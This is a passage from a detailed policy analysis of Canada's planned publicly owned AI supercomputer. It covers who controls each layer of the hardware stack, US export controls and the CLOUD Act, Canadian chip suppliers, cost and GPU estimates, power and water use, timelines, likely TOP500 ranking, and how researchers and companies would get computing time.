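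A public supercomputer with GPUs leased from an American company could thus meet the SCIP definition, while an American-owned commercial cloud would fail the fund's test. But SCIP has stricter technology requirements. Its bidders had to explain how they would audit code and manage foreign suppliers, whereas the fund's criteria, as McIntyre describes them, concern the provider and the data, so a Canadian-owned cloud could qualify for the sovereign rate even if all its chips came from Nvidia.

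### Who controls each layer

A supercomputer can stop working, leak data or change its behaviour through any of several layers, and different people have power over each.

| Layer | Who could cut it off | Who could inspect or change it | Main safeguard in the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | The owner or landlord | Anyone with physical access | Disclosure of the ultimate owner and foreign interests; entry controls |
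| Power | The utility or the province | The utility sees total use, not the computing jobs | Evidence of supply; backup power |
| Chips | The US government and the maker, by stopping new sales | The maker, at the design stage | Risk plans; contracts that limit lock-in |
| Firmware | The maker, by ending updates | The maker, and auditors if it lets them | Audit rights, including access to proprietary code |
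| System software | The vendor of any licensed product | The operator, if the code is open; otherwise the vendor | Open-source software where appropriate |
| Remote management | Anyone with administrator access | The same people | Canadian control of management and monitoring tools |
| Operating staff | Their employer, or the staff by leaving | Administrators can alter most of the system | Canadian decision-making and deep technical expertise |
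| Data | The operator, or a storage provider | Administrators, and providers under a court order | Encryption, separate environments, priority for Canadian storage |

Canada would have most control over the land, the building and the power. Even there, ISED did not prohibit foreign interests in the site.

If American chip sales to Canada stopped, the machine would keep running, because GPUs work without their maker's permission once the operator has bought them. It would shrink gradually as parts failed. If it started with 10,000 GPUs, lost 5 per cent of those remaining each year and received no replacements, it would still have about 7,700 after five years (10,000 × 0.95⁵). A stock of spares would slow the decline further. The serious loss would come when the operator wanted to replace ageing chips with models released after the cutoff, which it could not have stockpiled.

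Firmware is harder to deal with. This code, stored inside a device, starts the hardware before the operating system loads and controls it at the lowest level. Makers normally sign it cryptographically, so the device rejects any version they have not approved. This keeps out attackers but also prevents the owner from fixing a firmware fault without the maker.

ISED asked bidders to secure access to proprietary code under non-disclosure agreements, so that Canadian experts could review proposed changes to firmware and software. This would be valuable if a supplier agreed to it, but reading the source code proves little unless the experts can also confirm that the version installed on the machine was built from that code. If they find a fault, they still have to persuade the maker to fix it. The operator can refuse an update or try it on a few servers first, although refusing a security fix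 leaves the flaw in place.

The operator has much more freedom with open-source software. Canada's public clusters schedule their jobs with Slurm, an open-source program. Nvidia bought Slurm's main developer, SchedMD, in December 2025. If Nvidia neglected the program or favoured its own hardware, Canadian staff could keep using the existing code and modify it themselves.

They could not do the same with CUDA, the proprietary software through which most AI programs use Nvidia's GPUs. *Canada's AI data centre push isn't about sovereignty* (Shannon, 2026) treats this dependence as one reason that having the hardware in Canada is not enough. Popular tools such as PyTorch also run on AMD's chips, so many researchers could switch with modest changes. Those who have written specialised CUDA code would have much more work.

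Careless arrangements for remote management could undo the other protections. Servers usually contain a small separate computer that lets an administrator restart them, replace their software or monitor their condition remotely, even when the main processor is off. A foreign supplier with permanent access to these small computers could disable the machine in minutes. The guide's criterion for Canadian control covers these management interfaces, along with metadata such as records of who ran which job and when. A cautious operator would keep the management network off the public internet, give the supplier a connection only when its help is needed, and record what the supplier does.

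All these safeguards depend on staff. A Canadian university may have the legal right to reject a change, but that right is of little use if only the supplier's engineers understand the change. ISED therefore asked each bidder to show that the controlling institution could attract and keep its own experts. This may be the hardest sovereignty requirement to meet, because few people have built machines on this scale.

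### What US export controls allow

The US does not currently require a licence for advanced American AI chips just because they are going to Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, put a new rule into force on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule restores licence requirements for several groups of countries that already faced them and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Canada is not among these countries.

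Exporters may still need a US licence because of who owns the buyer or supplier. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) explains that they need one to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company operates elsewhere. An operator that bought advanced GPUs through Lenovo, the Chinese maker of Fir and Trillium, might therefore need US approval that it would not need if it bought from an American server maker.

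The November rule also affects how a Canadian owner may use chips it already has. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions by remotely using data centres in third countries. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Now a licence is required if a data centre anywhere in the world provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

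"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. For the main AI chips, a chip's score is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 990 × 16, or 15,800 units. The limit is about 760 H100s, more than Fir has. About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s would also reach it.

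A Canadian operator is unlikely to give that much of a public machine to Chinese companies, but three features of the rule would still affect how it works:

- A Canadian subsidiary of a Chinese company counts, so the operator would have to check who ultimately owns its industrial users.
- BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Machines in Kingston and British Columbia could fall under a single limit if the operators connected them closely enough.
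- The restriction covers later changes of use. A chip that entered Canada lawfully for university research could need a licence before the operator switched it to a prohibited use, even if the operator had not bought it from an American company.

This conflicts with ISED's requirement that Canadian institutions, not foreign governments, decide who may use the infrastructure. The practical effect is small for now, because Canada has its own reasons to keep sensitive technology from Chinese companies. But the US government has set a limit on the use of a machine it would neither own nor pay for, and it could lower that limit.

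Recent history suggests the rules may change during the machine's life. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide, with exceptions for close allies including Canada. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Rosenbaum and Levitt report that a year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that this announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It is an interim rule, open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS could revise it before the Canadian machine opens.

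### When the CLOUD Act could reach the data

The CLOUD Act is a 2018 American law about access to data. Congress passed it during a dispute over whether Microsoft had to give investigators emails it stored in Ireland. Shannon overstates the Act's reach in writing that it can force any company with US operations to turn over data stored in Canada.

Section 2713 of Title 18 of the US Code requires providers of electronic communication services and remote computing services to preserve or disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is, when they receive a valid order under the statute. A remote computing service is computer storage or processing offered "to the public". Investigators generally need a warrant from a judge to obtain the contents of a customer's files, and an American court must have jurisdiction over the provider.

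Applied to SCIP, these conditions depend more on who can get at the data than on where it is:

1. **A Canadian university owns and runs the machine and stores the data itself.** The Act probably does not reach the data. A US court would have to find that it has jurisdiction over the university and that a system open only to approved users serves the public.
2. **An American cloud company stores backups for the machine in Toronto.** The Act could reach the backups. They would be in Canada, but the company would have custody of them.
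3. **A company with American business owns the building.** Bell's parent company owns Ziply Fiber, an internet provider in the northwestern United States, which could give a court grounds to claim jurisdiction. As a landlord with no access to the computers, however, Bell would have no data to hand over.
4. **An American hardware maker receives error reports.** The supercomputer's files would stay out of its hands, but US investigators could seek the reports, under this Act or with an ordinary subpoena. Some error reports contain fragments of the data that a program was processing.

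Encryption helps in the second case if only the Canadian operator holds the keys, because the American company could then disclose only unreadable files. The CLOUD Act creates no new duty for providers to decrypt data. Encrypting stored files gives less protection while a job is running, because the processors normally work on readable data.

BCG's *Data centres are the new critical infrastructure* presents domestically controlled compute as protection from foreign compulsion. That is mostly right for data that no foreign provider can access, but American investigators could still request evidence from Canadian authorities under the two countries' legal-assistance treaty. Canadian control would still be a real gain, because a Canadian court would decide whether to hand over the data.

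### The case for Canadian-designed chips

Canada could reduce its dependence on Nvidia by buying chips designed in Canada. Since the early days of the Compute Strategy, semiconductor executives have asked the government to make cloud companies that receive federal money use Canadian chips and equipment. David Bennett, the chief customer officer of the chip designer Tenstorrent, told Hemmadi and McIntyre that "Canadian content is important". Tenstorrent wanted to sell its hardware or license its designs.

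Tenstorrent is still the most prominent candidate, but its nationality is now in question because the company, which started in Toronto in 2016, moved its headquarters to the United States in 2023. *Tenstorrent is lobbying Ottawa for data-centre funding and sovereign AI contracts* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the company had met Canadian officials five times in six months. Its updated lobbying registration of 4 November describes computing equipment in data centres in Markham and Toronto, and a separate proposed data centre with unnamed partners. The company told officials that its technology could strengthen the domestic supply chain and support defence. Analysts told McIntyre that Tenstorrent could reduce Canada's dependence on Nvidia, which has about 90 per cent of the market.

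The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, wants to define Canadian companies more narrowly and exclude businesses like Tenstorrent. It argues that economic policy would become meaningless if any foreign company with some local operations or a historical connection to Canada could qualify. But Douglas Soltys, the editor-in-chief of BetaKit, wrote in *Did Canada lose its AI chip champions?* (2026) that Solomon welcomed foreign companies that keep hiring in Canada. "They're investing in Canadian talent," the minister told him. Tenstorrent still has about 200 employees in Toronto.

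ISED's wording for SCIP is closer to Solomon's position. ISED counts hardware that is "Canadian-owned or -based" when judging whether a bid would serve as a testbed for Canadian technology. Tenstorrent could argue that its Toronto operations make it Canadian-based, but it would fail the ownership test that the access fund applies to cloud providers.

Its chips would also give Canada less legal independence than the word "domestic" implies. The United States claims authority over some advanced chips made abroad if the manufacturer used American technology or software, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps this authority worldwide. Nearly every advanced chip factory relies on American tools, and Canada has no factory for leading-edge processors. A chip designed by a wholly Canadian company and made in Taiwan could therefore still fall under US export controls.

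The better argument for a second supplier is bargaining power, because an operator that has already moved some of its work to another company's chips can credibly threaten to buy more of them. Tenstorrent, a chip designer with engineers in Toronto, may also be more willing than Nvidia to let Canadian experts inspect its firmware, particularly if public money depends on it. It already publishes much of its software as open source. The supercomputer's testbed would be a low-risk place to try its chips.

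Canada would still need a way to keep Tenstorrent's support if the company changed owners. The American company AMD has absorbed two other Toronto chip designers, Untether AI and Taalas. The contract could require Tenstorrent to deposit its source code with a Canadian third party and let the operator use it if support ended.

### Whether the machine would be "sovereign"

The government's case for Canadian control rests on ownership and operation. Wall promised a machine that would let Canada build AI "on our own terms", and Solomon has said that Canada must own "the tools and the rules that matter". Nvidia's *Canada Goes All In on AI*, which quotes Solomon, also credits Telus's AI data centre with full control within Canadian borders, although the centre runs on Nvidia's chips and software. Nvidia has an interest in a definition that its products satisfy. The Canadian Shield Institute, which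 has no such interest, also puts ownership first. McIntyre reports that its managing director, Vass Bednar, called the access fund's test "the clearest definition we've seen".

Critics reply that a Canadian owner has little power if it cannot get chips. MacMillan, in *Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, argues that a shortage or a new export restriction would hurt Canadian data centres wherever they were located, because they depend on American chips and Taiwanese semiconductors. He gives the example of Bell, which announced a "sovereign" AI network in May 2025 with the American company Groq as its only supplier for inference, which means running finished models. At the time, Groq offered an alternative to Nvidia, but seven months after the announcement, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder.

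Shannon cites an ISED slide from August 2025 that marks the CoreWeave data centre in Cambridge as part of the AI Compute Challenge, which supports the link Lockwood inferred. Another internal document suggests that CoreWeave was attractive because its deal with Nvidia gave it early access to new GPUs. On this evidence, officials put quick access to chips ahead of Canadian ownership when they had to choose. SCIP's ownership rules would prevent some choices of that kind, but they would not end the dependence on Nvidia.

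The critics are right about dependence, but owning the machine would still give Canada more control. A foreign cloud company can raise its prices, close an account or refuse to serve a whole class of users. A Canadian institution that owned its machine could keep it available to ocean scientists during a trade dispute, at least until the hardware wore out.

A third view is that some dependence is unavoidable, so governments should look for reliable partners. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the American think tank CNAS, tracks 185 government-backed projects worldwide and finds that Nvidia supplies GPUs to 45 per cent of those that build infrastructure. It concludes that national data centres shift dependence on American technology from one layer to another. It advises governments to choose the layers that matter most to them and accept foreign suppliers for the rest.

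Canada has partly adopted this approach. Working with trusted allies was one of the six pillars the government set out in spring 2026, and in October the government agreed to join the European supercomputing program (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). Canadian researchers could use European machines if their own failed. Those machines would help less in a dispute with the United States, since many also run on American chips.

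MacMillan's strongest objection is that Canada, unlike countries that make something essential, cannot bargain when supplies run short. That objection applies here too. An alliance protects Canada best if its partners would also lose something by cutting Canada off. Until Canada has that kind of leverage in AI hardware, its best protection is a purchase contract that guarantees deliveries, spare parts, access to code and a design that can accept another company's chips.

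## What $890 million and 18 months can buy

The federal money would probably buy about 6,200 GPUs, though anything from 4,500 to 8,300 is plausible. That would be more than the leading American university supercomputer has today, but with Nvidia's current chips it would not put Canada in the world's top ten. The winner could open a first phase within 18 months of signing if it already had a supplier and a site with power. If it had to run a tender first, it would probably be late.

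### What foreign machines cost

Four public AI machines abroad can serve as comparisons. Isambard-AI is at the University of Bristol in England. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and partner countries buy supercomputers, has ordered LUMI-AI for Kajaani, Finland, and Mimer for Linköping, Sweden. The US Department of Energy plans Solstice with Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois.

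| | Isambard-AI | LUMI-AI | Mimer | Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 5,448 | Not announced | 400 | 100,000 |
| Cost | £225 million (about $420 million) | €387.8 million (about $630 million) | €29.8 million (about $48 million) | Not announced |
| What the cost covers | Construction, delivery and rollout | Purchase, delivery, installation and maintenance | Purchase, delivery, installation and maintenance | Not announced |
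| Power | Under 5 megawatts | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Funding or tender | Funding in late 2023 | Tender in May 2025, contract in August 2026 | Tender in May 2025, contract in April 2026 | Announcement in October 2025 |
| Service | First phase in 2024, full system in mid-2025 | Planned for the second half of 2027 | Installation planned for late 2026 | No date |

The conversions assume that one US dollar is worth 1.40 Canadian dollars. *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* (Kelly, 2026) gives the LUMI-AI price in both euros and US dollars, which makes a euro worth about 1.62 Canadian dollars. *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know* (TechFinitive) gives the Isambard-AI price in both pounds and US dollars, which makes a pound worth about 1.87 Canadian dollars.

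Solstice is useful only for comparing size. E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* reported that the Department of Energy gave neither a cost nor a delivery date, and Lockwood found it unclear who was paying for the machine or where it would go. Even its smaller companion, Equinox, is supposed to have 10,000 GPUs.

### How many GPUs Canada could buy

The number of GPUs, *N*, depends on the budget *B*, the share *h* that pays for the installed machine, and the cost *c* of each installed GPU:

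*N* = *hB* / *c*

Here *c* is much more than the price of a chip. It includes each GPU's share of the servers, network, storage and installation.

**Budget.** The estimate uses the full $890 million and assumes no money from provinces, companies or the bidders themselves.

The estimate assumes that 60 to 75 per cent of the budget is spent on the machine. Isambard-AI will cost roughly £75 million to run over five years, according to TechFinitive, so construction accounts for 75 per cent of its £300 million total. For LUMI-AI, the hardware contract is 63 per cent of a total that Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) puts at more than €612 million.

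Isambard-AI cost about $77,000 per GPU and Mimer about $121,000. Mimer's chips are a generation newer, and its price includes maintenance. *Bull announces AI infrastructure contract for Mimer AI Factory in Sweden* (Milburn, 2026) describes the contract as lasting five years. *Bull to deliver AI-optimised supercomputer for Mimer AI Factory* (NAISS, 2026) also lists storage for sensitive data, a section of ordinary processors and a cloud software system, whose cost is spread over only 400 GPUs. A Canadian buyer with a much larger order should pay less per GPU for the same generation of chip, so the estimate is $80,000 to $120,000 per GPU.

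| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent on the machine | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Money for the machine | $534 million | $623 million | $668 million |
| Cost per installed GPU | $120,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Number of GPUs | 4,450 | 6,230 | 8,340 |

Torys's figure of more than $30 million of computing equipment per megawatt gives a rough check on the estimate of $80,000 per GPU. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, a megawatt supports 500 GPUs, so the equipment costs more than $60,000 per GPU. That excludes the building and several years of maintenance, so $80,000 is possible but optimistic.

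ISED warned bidders in the program guide that the best GPUs had recently become much more expensive because of supply problems, and that prices could remain volatile. If the cost per GPU rose by a quarter after the winner submitted its bid, the middle case would buy about 5,000 GPUs instead of 6,230. A fixed-price contract would protect the winner, but the supplier would charge more to take on that risk.

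Outside money could pay for a larger machine. At $100,000 each, 10,000 GPUs would cost $1 billion, which is $377 million more than the middle case provides. If a partner paid for the building, as Bell proposes to do in Kingston, some federal money would be freed for chips, though the operator might owe rent.

Even the middle case would give Canadian researchers much more computing capacity. The Texas machine Horizon uses Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and its published specifications imply that each can do about two and a half times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100. On that basis, 6,230 of them would equal about 15,600 H100s, which is seven or eight times the GPU capacity of Canada's general academic clusters, including Trillium's expansion.

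Meta reported using 30.84 million H100-hours to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, which was near the frontier when it was released in 2024. Canadian researchers could repeat that run on the middle-case machine, but it would take the whole machine about twelve weeks, assuming it ran as efficiently as Meta's.

### Power and the electricity bill

Isambard-AI draws less than 5 megawatts, or about 0.9 kilowatts per GPU, according to *Isambard-AI* (2024), a technical paper on its design. Newer GPUs need more power. A standard rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws about 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per GPU, before storage and other equipment. The estimate therefore assumes 2 kilowatts per GPU and adds 20 per cent for cooling and other overhead.

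It also assumes that electricity costs 6 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and that the machine runs at full power all year. Actual prices vary by province and contract, and real machines are sometimes idle.

| | Low case | Middle case | High case | With outside money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 4,450 | 6,230 | 8,340 | 10,000 |
| Total power | 10.7 MW | 15.0 MW | 20.0 MW | 24.0 MW |
| Electricity a year | 94 GWh | 131 GWh | 175 GWh | 210 GWh |
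| Annual bill at 6 cents | $5.6 million | $7.9 million | $10.5 million | $12.6 million |
| Annual bill at 10 cents | $9.4 million | $13.1 million | $17.5 million | $21.0 million |

ISED's usual 15 per cent limit on operational spending may allow roughly $19 million a year. Electricity for the middle case would use between 41 and 69 per cent of that. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a 10,000-GPU machine would exceed the limit even without insurance or administration.

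The limit is less tight than it looks from the annual figure, because the machine would not run for all seven years. If first service starts in July 2028, the seven-year total of $134 million would be spread over less than five years of operation, or about $28 million a year. The limit may also exclude some or all of the electricity, since the guide lists facility operations separately.

Running costs make up 25 per cent of Isambard-AI's total cost. The same share of $890 million is about $223 million, $45 million more than even ISED's higher limit of 20 per cent would allow. If ISED counted all running costs towards the limit, the winner would need outside money or revenue from companies to operate a machine with a similar cost breakdown.

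Efficient cooling would lower costs a little. Isambard-AI uses only about 6 per cent extra power for cooling, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. If the Canadian operator cut its overhead from 20 to 7 per cent, close to what SFU reports for its present data centre, the middle case would need 1.6 megawatts less, saving roughly $1 million a year.

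### Whether 18 months is enough

Other countries have opened machines within 18 months of choosing a supplier:

- **Arrhenius, Sweden.** The buyers selected HPE in July 2025 to supply this machine of 1,528 GPUs, according to NAISS's *Arrhenius*. They inaugurated it on 8 September 2026, as EuroHPC JU (2026) reported, about 14 months later.
- **Lux, United States.** The Department of Energy announced this machine in October 2025, and Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, reported in November 2026 that it was live. That took about 13 months.
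- **Isambard-AI, England.** The University of Bristol puts the construction phase at under 18 months. The government confirmed the money in late 2023, and ordinary users arrived in August 2025.

These machines show that 18 months is achievable, but their timelines look shorter because the count starts late. Sweden first announced Arrhenius in 2023, according to Datacenter Forum. The tender for LUMI-AI opened in May 2025, and EuroHPC JU did not sign with the supplier until the end of August 2026, so 15 months passed before anyone could begin installing hardware. Mimer's tender took 11 months.

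Whether the system opens on time therefore depends heavily on what the winner has arranged before it signs with the government. If it signs on 1 January 2027, the target is 1 July 2028. If it already has a supplier and matches Arrhenius's 14 months, the system would open in March 2028, four months early. Running an 11-month tender first would delay the opening to February 2029, seven months late. Canadian universities generally have to put purchases this large out to open tender, so a university bidder would have needed to start well before the award. ISED gives bidders marks for having supply agreements and guaranteed allocations in place.

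Four months is little slack, because these projects often run late. The designers of Isambard-AI expected the full system by the end of 2024, about half a year before it was ready. Arrhenius should have opened for general use in June 2026, three months before its inauguration. The Swedish Research Council's *Sweden is establishing an AI factory with the support of EuroHPC JU* (2024) said the aim was to have all seven of the first European AI-factory machines running during 2025 and 2026. LUMI-AI, one of the seven, will now open in the second half of 2027 at the earliest.

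A phased opening is the best protection against delay. Isambard-AI's operators ran a first phase with hundreds of GPUs while they prepared the main site. If the Canadian winner opened with a quarter of the middle-case machine, it would need about 1,560 GPUs and 3.7 megawatts. Researchers would have more than twice as many GPUs as Fir has, and each would be faster. ISED could reasonably call that a significant service.

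### Chips and grid connections

The winner would be a small customer in a crowded market. An order for 6,230 GPUs would be about 6 per cent of the number planned for Solstice. Kelly (2026), in *‘Now, compute is revenue’*, reports that Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 117 per cent in a year and that supply problems remained a concern. Public buyers are competing too. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Floods Europe With 35 Supercomputers Spanning 23 Countries*, reports that 35 new European machines will use Nvidia hardware.

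Suppliers have some reason to serve a national project that brings publicity and a long relationship. But a supplier's letter of support is worth much less than an allocation with delivery dates and penalties for missing them. A design that could use either Nvidia or AMD chips would give the winner a second possible supplier, although switching late would mean redesigning racks, cooling and software.

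Power could cause a longer delay than chips. A site with 15 megawatts of spare capacity at a nearby substation might need only new cables and switchgear. If another site needed a new substation that took 24 months from signing, the full machine could not run there before January 2029, even if every GPU arrived early. The winner could still open a small first phase on the power already available.

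British Columbia rations electricity for data centres, so the partners in the joint bid would need to know whether SFU's half, as a university research machine, has to compete for that ration or can draw on the university's existing supply. A bidder that relied on a feasibility study instead of a supply contract could lose the capacity to another customer.

The building is the other risk. Isambard-AI's hardware sits in modules that look like four large shipping containers joined together, rather than in a conventional building. The University of Bristol credits the modules with speeding up deployment and cutting construction emissions by about 72 per cent. Bell could use similar modules in Kingston for a first phase while it finished a permanent facility.

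### Water, heat and neighbours

Liquid cooling does not necessarily use much water. At Isambard-AI, a mixture of water and coolant circulates through small pipes beside the chips, carries the heat outside and returns to be reused. Water consumption depends on whether the operator cools the outdoor pipes by blowing air over them or by evaporating water.

Evaporating a litre of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so evaporative cooling takes about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. If the middle-case machine shed all its heat this way, it would evaporate nearly 200 million litres a year, or about 80 Olympic swimming pools. It would need somewhat more water than that, because cooling towers also flush out water to remove minerals.

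A Canadian operator should be able to use far less water. Winter air in Kingston is cold enough to do most of the cooling, and the air in coastal British Columbia is cool for much of the year. However, air coolers need more fans, which use electricity and make noise that could disturb neighbours.

The heat can be useful if someone nearby needs it. LUMI-AI will feed surplus heat into Kajaani's district heating network, according to CSC's *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*. Bell and Queen's plan to recapture heat in Kingston, but the heat's value will depend on how many buildings they can connect and how much heat those buildings need in summer.

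Local objections to data centres usually concern electricity, water, noise or land. This machine's electricity use would be easier to defend than that of most commercial projects. Its 15 megawatts would be little more than 1 per cent of the power Bell plans for its data centre in Saskatchewan. Noise and land concerns depend on the exact plot, so the partners should publish the site plan, expected noise and annual water use before construction. A permit dispute could use up the few months of slack in the schedule.

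### Where the machine would rank

Horizon is the best guide to how a Canadian machine with Nvidia chips would score on the TOP500 test. Yarbrough (2026), in *Horizon Opens to Early Users*, reports that Horizon's 4,000 Blackwell GPUs reached 132 petaflops and 24th place in November 2026. At the same 33 teraflops per GPU, the Canadian machine would score 147 petaflops in the low case, 206 in the middle case and 275 in the high case.

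All three would fall between 12th and 23rd on the November list. LUMI, the Finnish machine that LUMI-AI will follow, ranked 11th with 379.7 petaflops, according to the German IT company Fame Systems (2026). TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten between June and November. Canada would need about 11,500 Blackwell GPUs to match LUMI, which would cost $1.15 billion at $100,000 each.

The machine would rank very differently with different chips. CSC expects LUMI-AI to have nearly double LUMI's capability in conventional high-performance computing. If that carried over to the TOP500 test, LUMI-AI would score around 750 petaflops, well within the current top 10. Its contract price of about $630 million is 71 per cent of the SCIP money. Queen's and SFU's goal of building a top-10 machine in Kingston is therefore realistic if they buy similar hardware at a similar price.

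LUMI-AI's AMD chips are well suited to the test because AMD designed them for traditional scientific simulations as well as AI. Nvidia, by contrast, cut native 64-bit performance from about 40 trillion operations per second in the original Blackwell, Horizon's chip, to about 1.3 trillion in its successor, Blackwell Ultra. A machine with 6,230 Blackwell Ultras would be a powerful AI system, but its native 64-bit performance would be about 8 petaflops, less than Trillium's current score.

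Horizon and Isambard-AI show the same mismatch on a smaller scale. Horizon scores 39 per cent lower than Isambard-AI on the TOP500 test, yet its published specifications imply nearly twice the 16-bit performance. A bidder seeking a high TOP500 rank could therefore choose the wrong chips for most users. ISED should instead judge the bids on how quickly they would run the AI and simulation jobs that Canadian researchers have.

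The government's promise of one of the world's most advanced public supercomputers is plausible by university standards. The Texas centre that runs Horizon has nearly 5,500 GPUs in total, which Yarbrough describes as the highest concentration of computing power at any American university. The middle case would exceed that total, but it would fall far short of the largest public machines if the Department of Energy builds Solstice as planned.

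### How quickly it would fall behind

Competing supercomputers will be faster by 2028. In June 2025, the tenth-place machine on the TOP500 list scored 241.2 petaflops. A year later, LUMI missed the top ten with 379.7 petaflops, so the threshold had risen by at least 57 per cent. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) put a new Chinese machine, LineShine, in first place that June with 2.198 exaflops.

Several more large machines should arrive before Canada's or soon after. LUMI-AI is due in 2027, and the American laboratory at Oak Ridge expects Discovery in 2028, according to TechInformed. Equinox would score about 330 petaflops at Horizon's rate if its operators submitted a result. A middle-case Canadian machine entering the list in 2028 would therefore be more likely to rank between 20th and 35th than in the teens.

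Canada's machine could later fall quickly in the rankings. *All-AMD LUMI Becomes Europe's Most Powerful Supercomputer*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that LUMI ranked third in 2022, and it took about four years to drop out of the top ten. Canada's machine would start lower, where systems are closer in performance. Fir lost more than 30 places in under 18 months. By March 2033, when the federal funding ends, the new machine could easily be outside the top 50. The main reason for doubt is that the November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, and the machine would fall more slowly if turnover stayed that low.

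Canada could fall more slowly in the ranking and still not keep up with commercial AI. At the power use assumed here, Bell's planned 1.2 gigawatts in Saskatchewan could power about 500,000 GPUs, 80 times the number in the middle case.

The winner could slow the machine's ageing by buying hardware in stages. Suppose it spent half its hardware budget for a July 2028 opening and the other half two years later, when a dollar bought twice as much computing. Compared with buying everything at the start, this would give users half the capacity for the first two years and 50 per cent more after that. By March 2033, the machine would have provided about 8 per cent more computing in total.

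In this example, staged buying provides more computing in total only if the later money buys at least 1.7 times as much computing per dollar as the early money. If prices did not improve at all, it would provide 21 per cent less. GPU prices have risen recently, so the winner should probably buy most of the machine early and hold back a smaller sum for a later upgrade, with racks, power and cooling that can accept the next generation of chips.

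## Who would use the machine and who would pay after 2033

ISED has ranked the machine's users but has not said how much time each group will get. The program's first objective is to meet the needs of Canadian researchers, and the next is to support access for "innovative Canadian businesses". Bidders had to plan for a "portion" of the computing time to go to industry, but ISED set no minimum, maximum or price. Federal funding ends on 31 March 2033, probably less than five years after the machine opens.

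### What ISED has decided about access

In the program guide, ISED describes business use as research and development. A company could train or test a model on the machine but probably could not run a finished product there for its customers.

Bidders could choose whether to propose charging companies for proprietary work, meaning work whose results the company keeps to itself. ISED wants any charges to follow a transparent cost-recovery model, with the revenue spent on operations, maintenance or new hardware.

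ISED also asked for a plan to support joint research between companies and universities, but did not specify whether a joint project would count as academic or industrial use. If it counts as academic, a company with a university partner might get free computing time for work that a competitor has to pay for.

It is also unclear who would set the rules for companies' access. ISED assigns the allocation of computing time to the National Service Layer, but it scores bidders for the Build Layer on the eligibility criteria and priorities they propose for industrial users. The winning bidder could promise companies access that the service provider later refuses. ISED makes both organisations responsible for governing services, so they would have to settle such conflicts between them.

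### How researchers get computing time now

The Alliance's national platform serves more than 20,000 researchers, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *2024 Resource Allocations Competition Results*. Those with modest needs use the Rapid Access Service, which does not require them to compete. Anyone who needs more enters the annual Resource Allocation Competition:

1. **Application.** A professor applies in the autumn, for a research group or for a platform that many researchers share. The latest round closed on 3 November 2026, according to SHARCNET's *Press Releases*. Carleton University's *Digital Research Alliance of Canada* (2024), a notice to its researchers, explains that lead applicants must be faculty members at a Canadian academic institution.
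2. **Review.** A technical review covers the computing plan, and a science review covers the research itself.
3. **Scaling.** Requests for GPUs exceed the supply, so the Alliance reduces them.
4. **Award.** The new allocations usually begin the following spring and last a year.

An award raises a group's priority in the queue but does not reserve particular GPUs. If a group wins 20 GPU-years, the scheduling software is designed to give it an average of 20 GPUs over the year. The group moves up the queue if it has recently used fewer than that, and moves down if it has used, for example, 60 for a month.

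This process suits research that people can plan a year ahead. A group that missed the November 2026 deadline would normally have to wait until spring 2028 for an award. Companies cannot apply on their own, so the National Service Layer would need a separate, faster process for them.

A committee with members from each host site and regional partner oversees the competition, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide*. If the National Service Layer kept this arrangement, the builder of the new machine would have a say in who used it, which would weaken the separation between the two layers.

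### Whether the service will be ready in time

As of 6 December 2026, ISED does not appear to have chosen a provider for the National Service Layer or opened a competition for one. In its FAQ, ISED promised only to publish updates when it had them.

The government will also choose the builder later than ISED first expected. At the end of October, Solomon said the government would name the winner "early in the new year", McLauchlan reported. If the parties then signed an agreement on 1 April 2027, the 18-month target would fall on 1 October 2028.

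The service provider would have to be ready well before that date. The competition that opens around September 2027 will decide allocations for the year starting in spring 2028. To include the new machine in that round, the provider would need its rules ready within about five months of the signing. Otherwise it would have to hold a special round in 2028.

ISED has not published a plan for what to do if the machine is ready before the service. The builder could first invite a few experienced groups to test it for faults, as supercomputer operators often do. After a few months, someone would have to choose projects for the whole country. The Alliance is the obvious stopgap because it already runs the accounts and the competition, and ISED requires the new machine to work with those systems.

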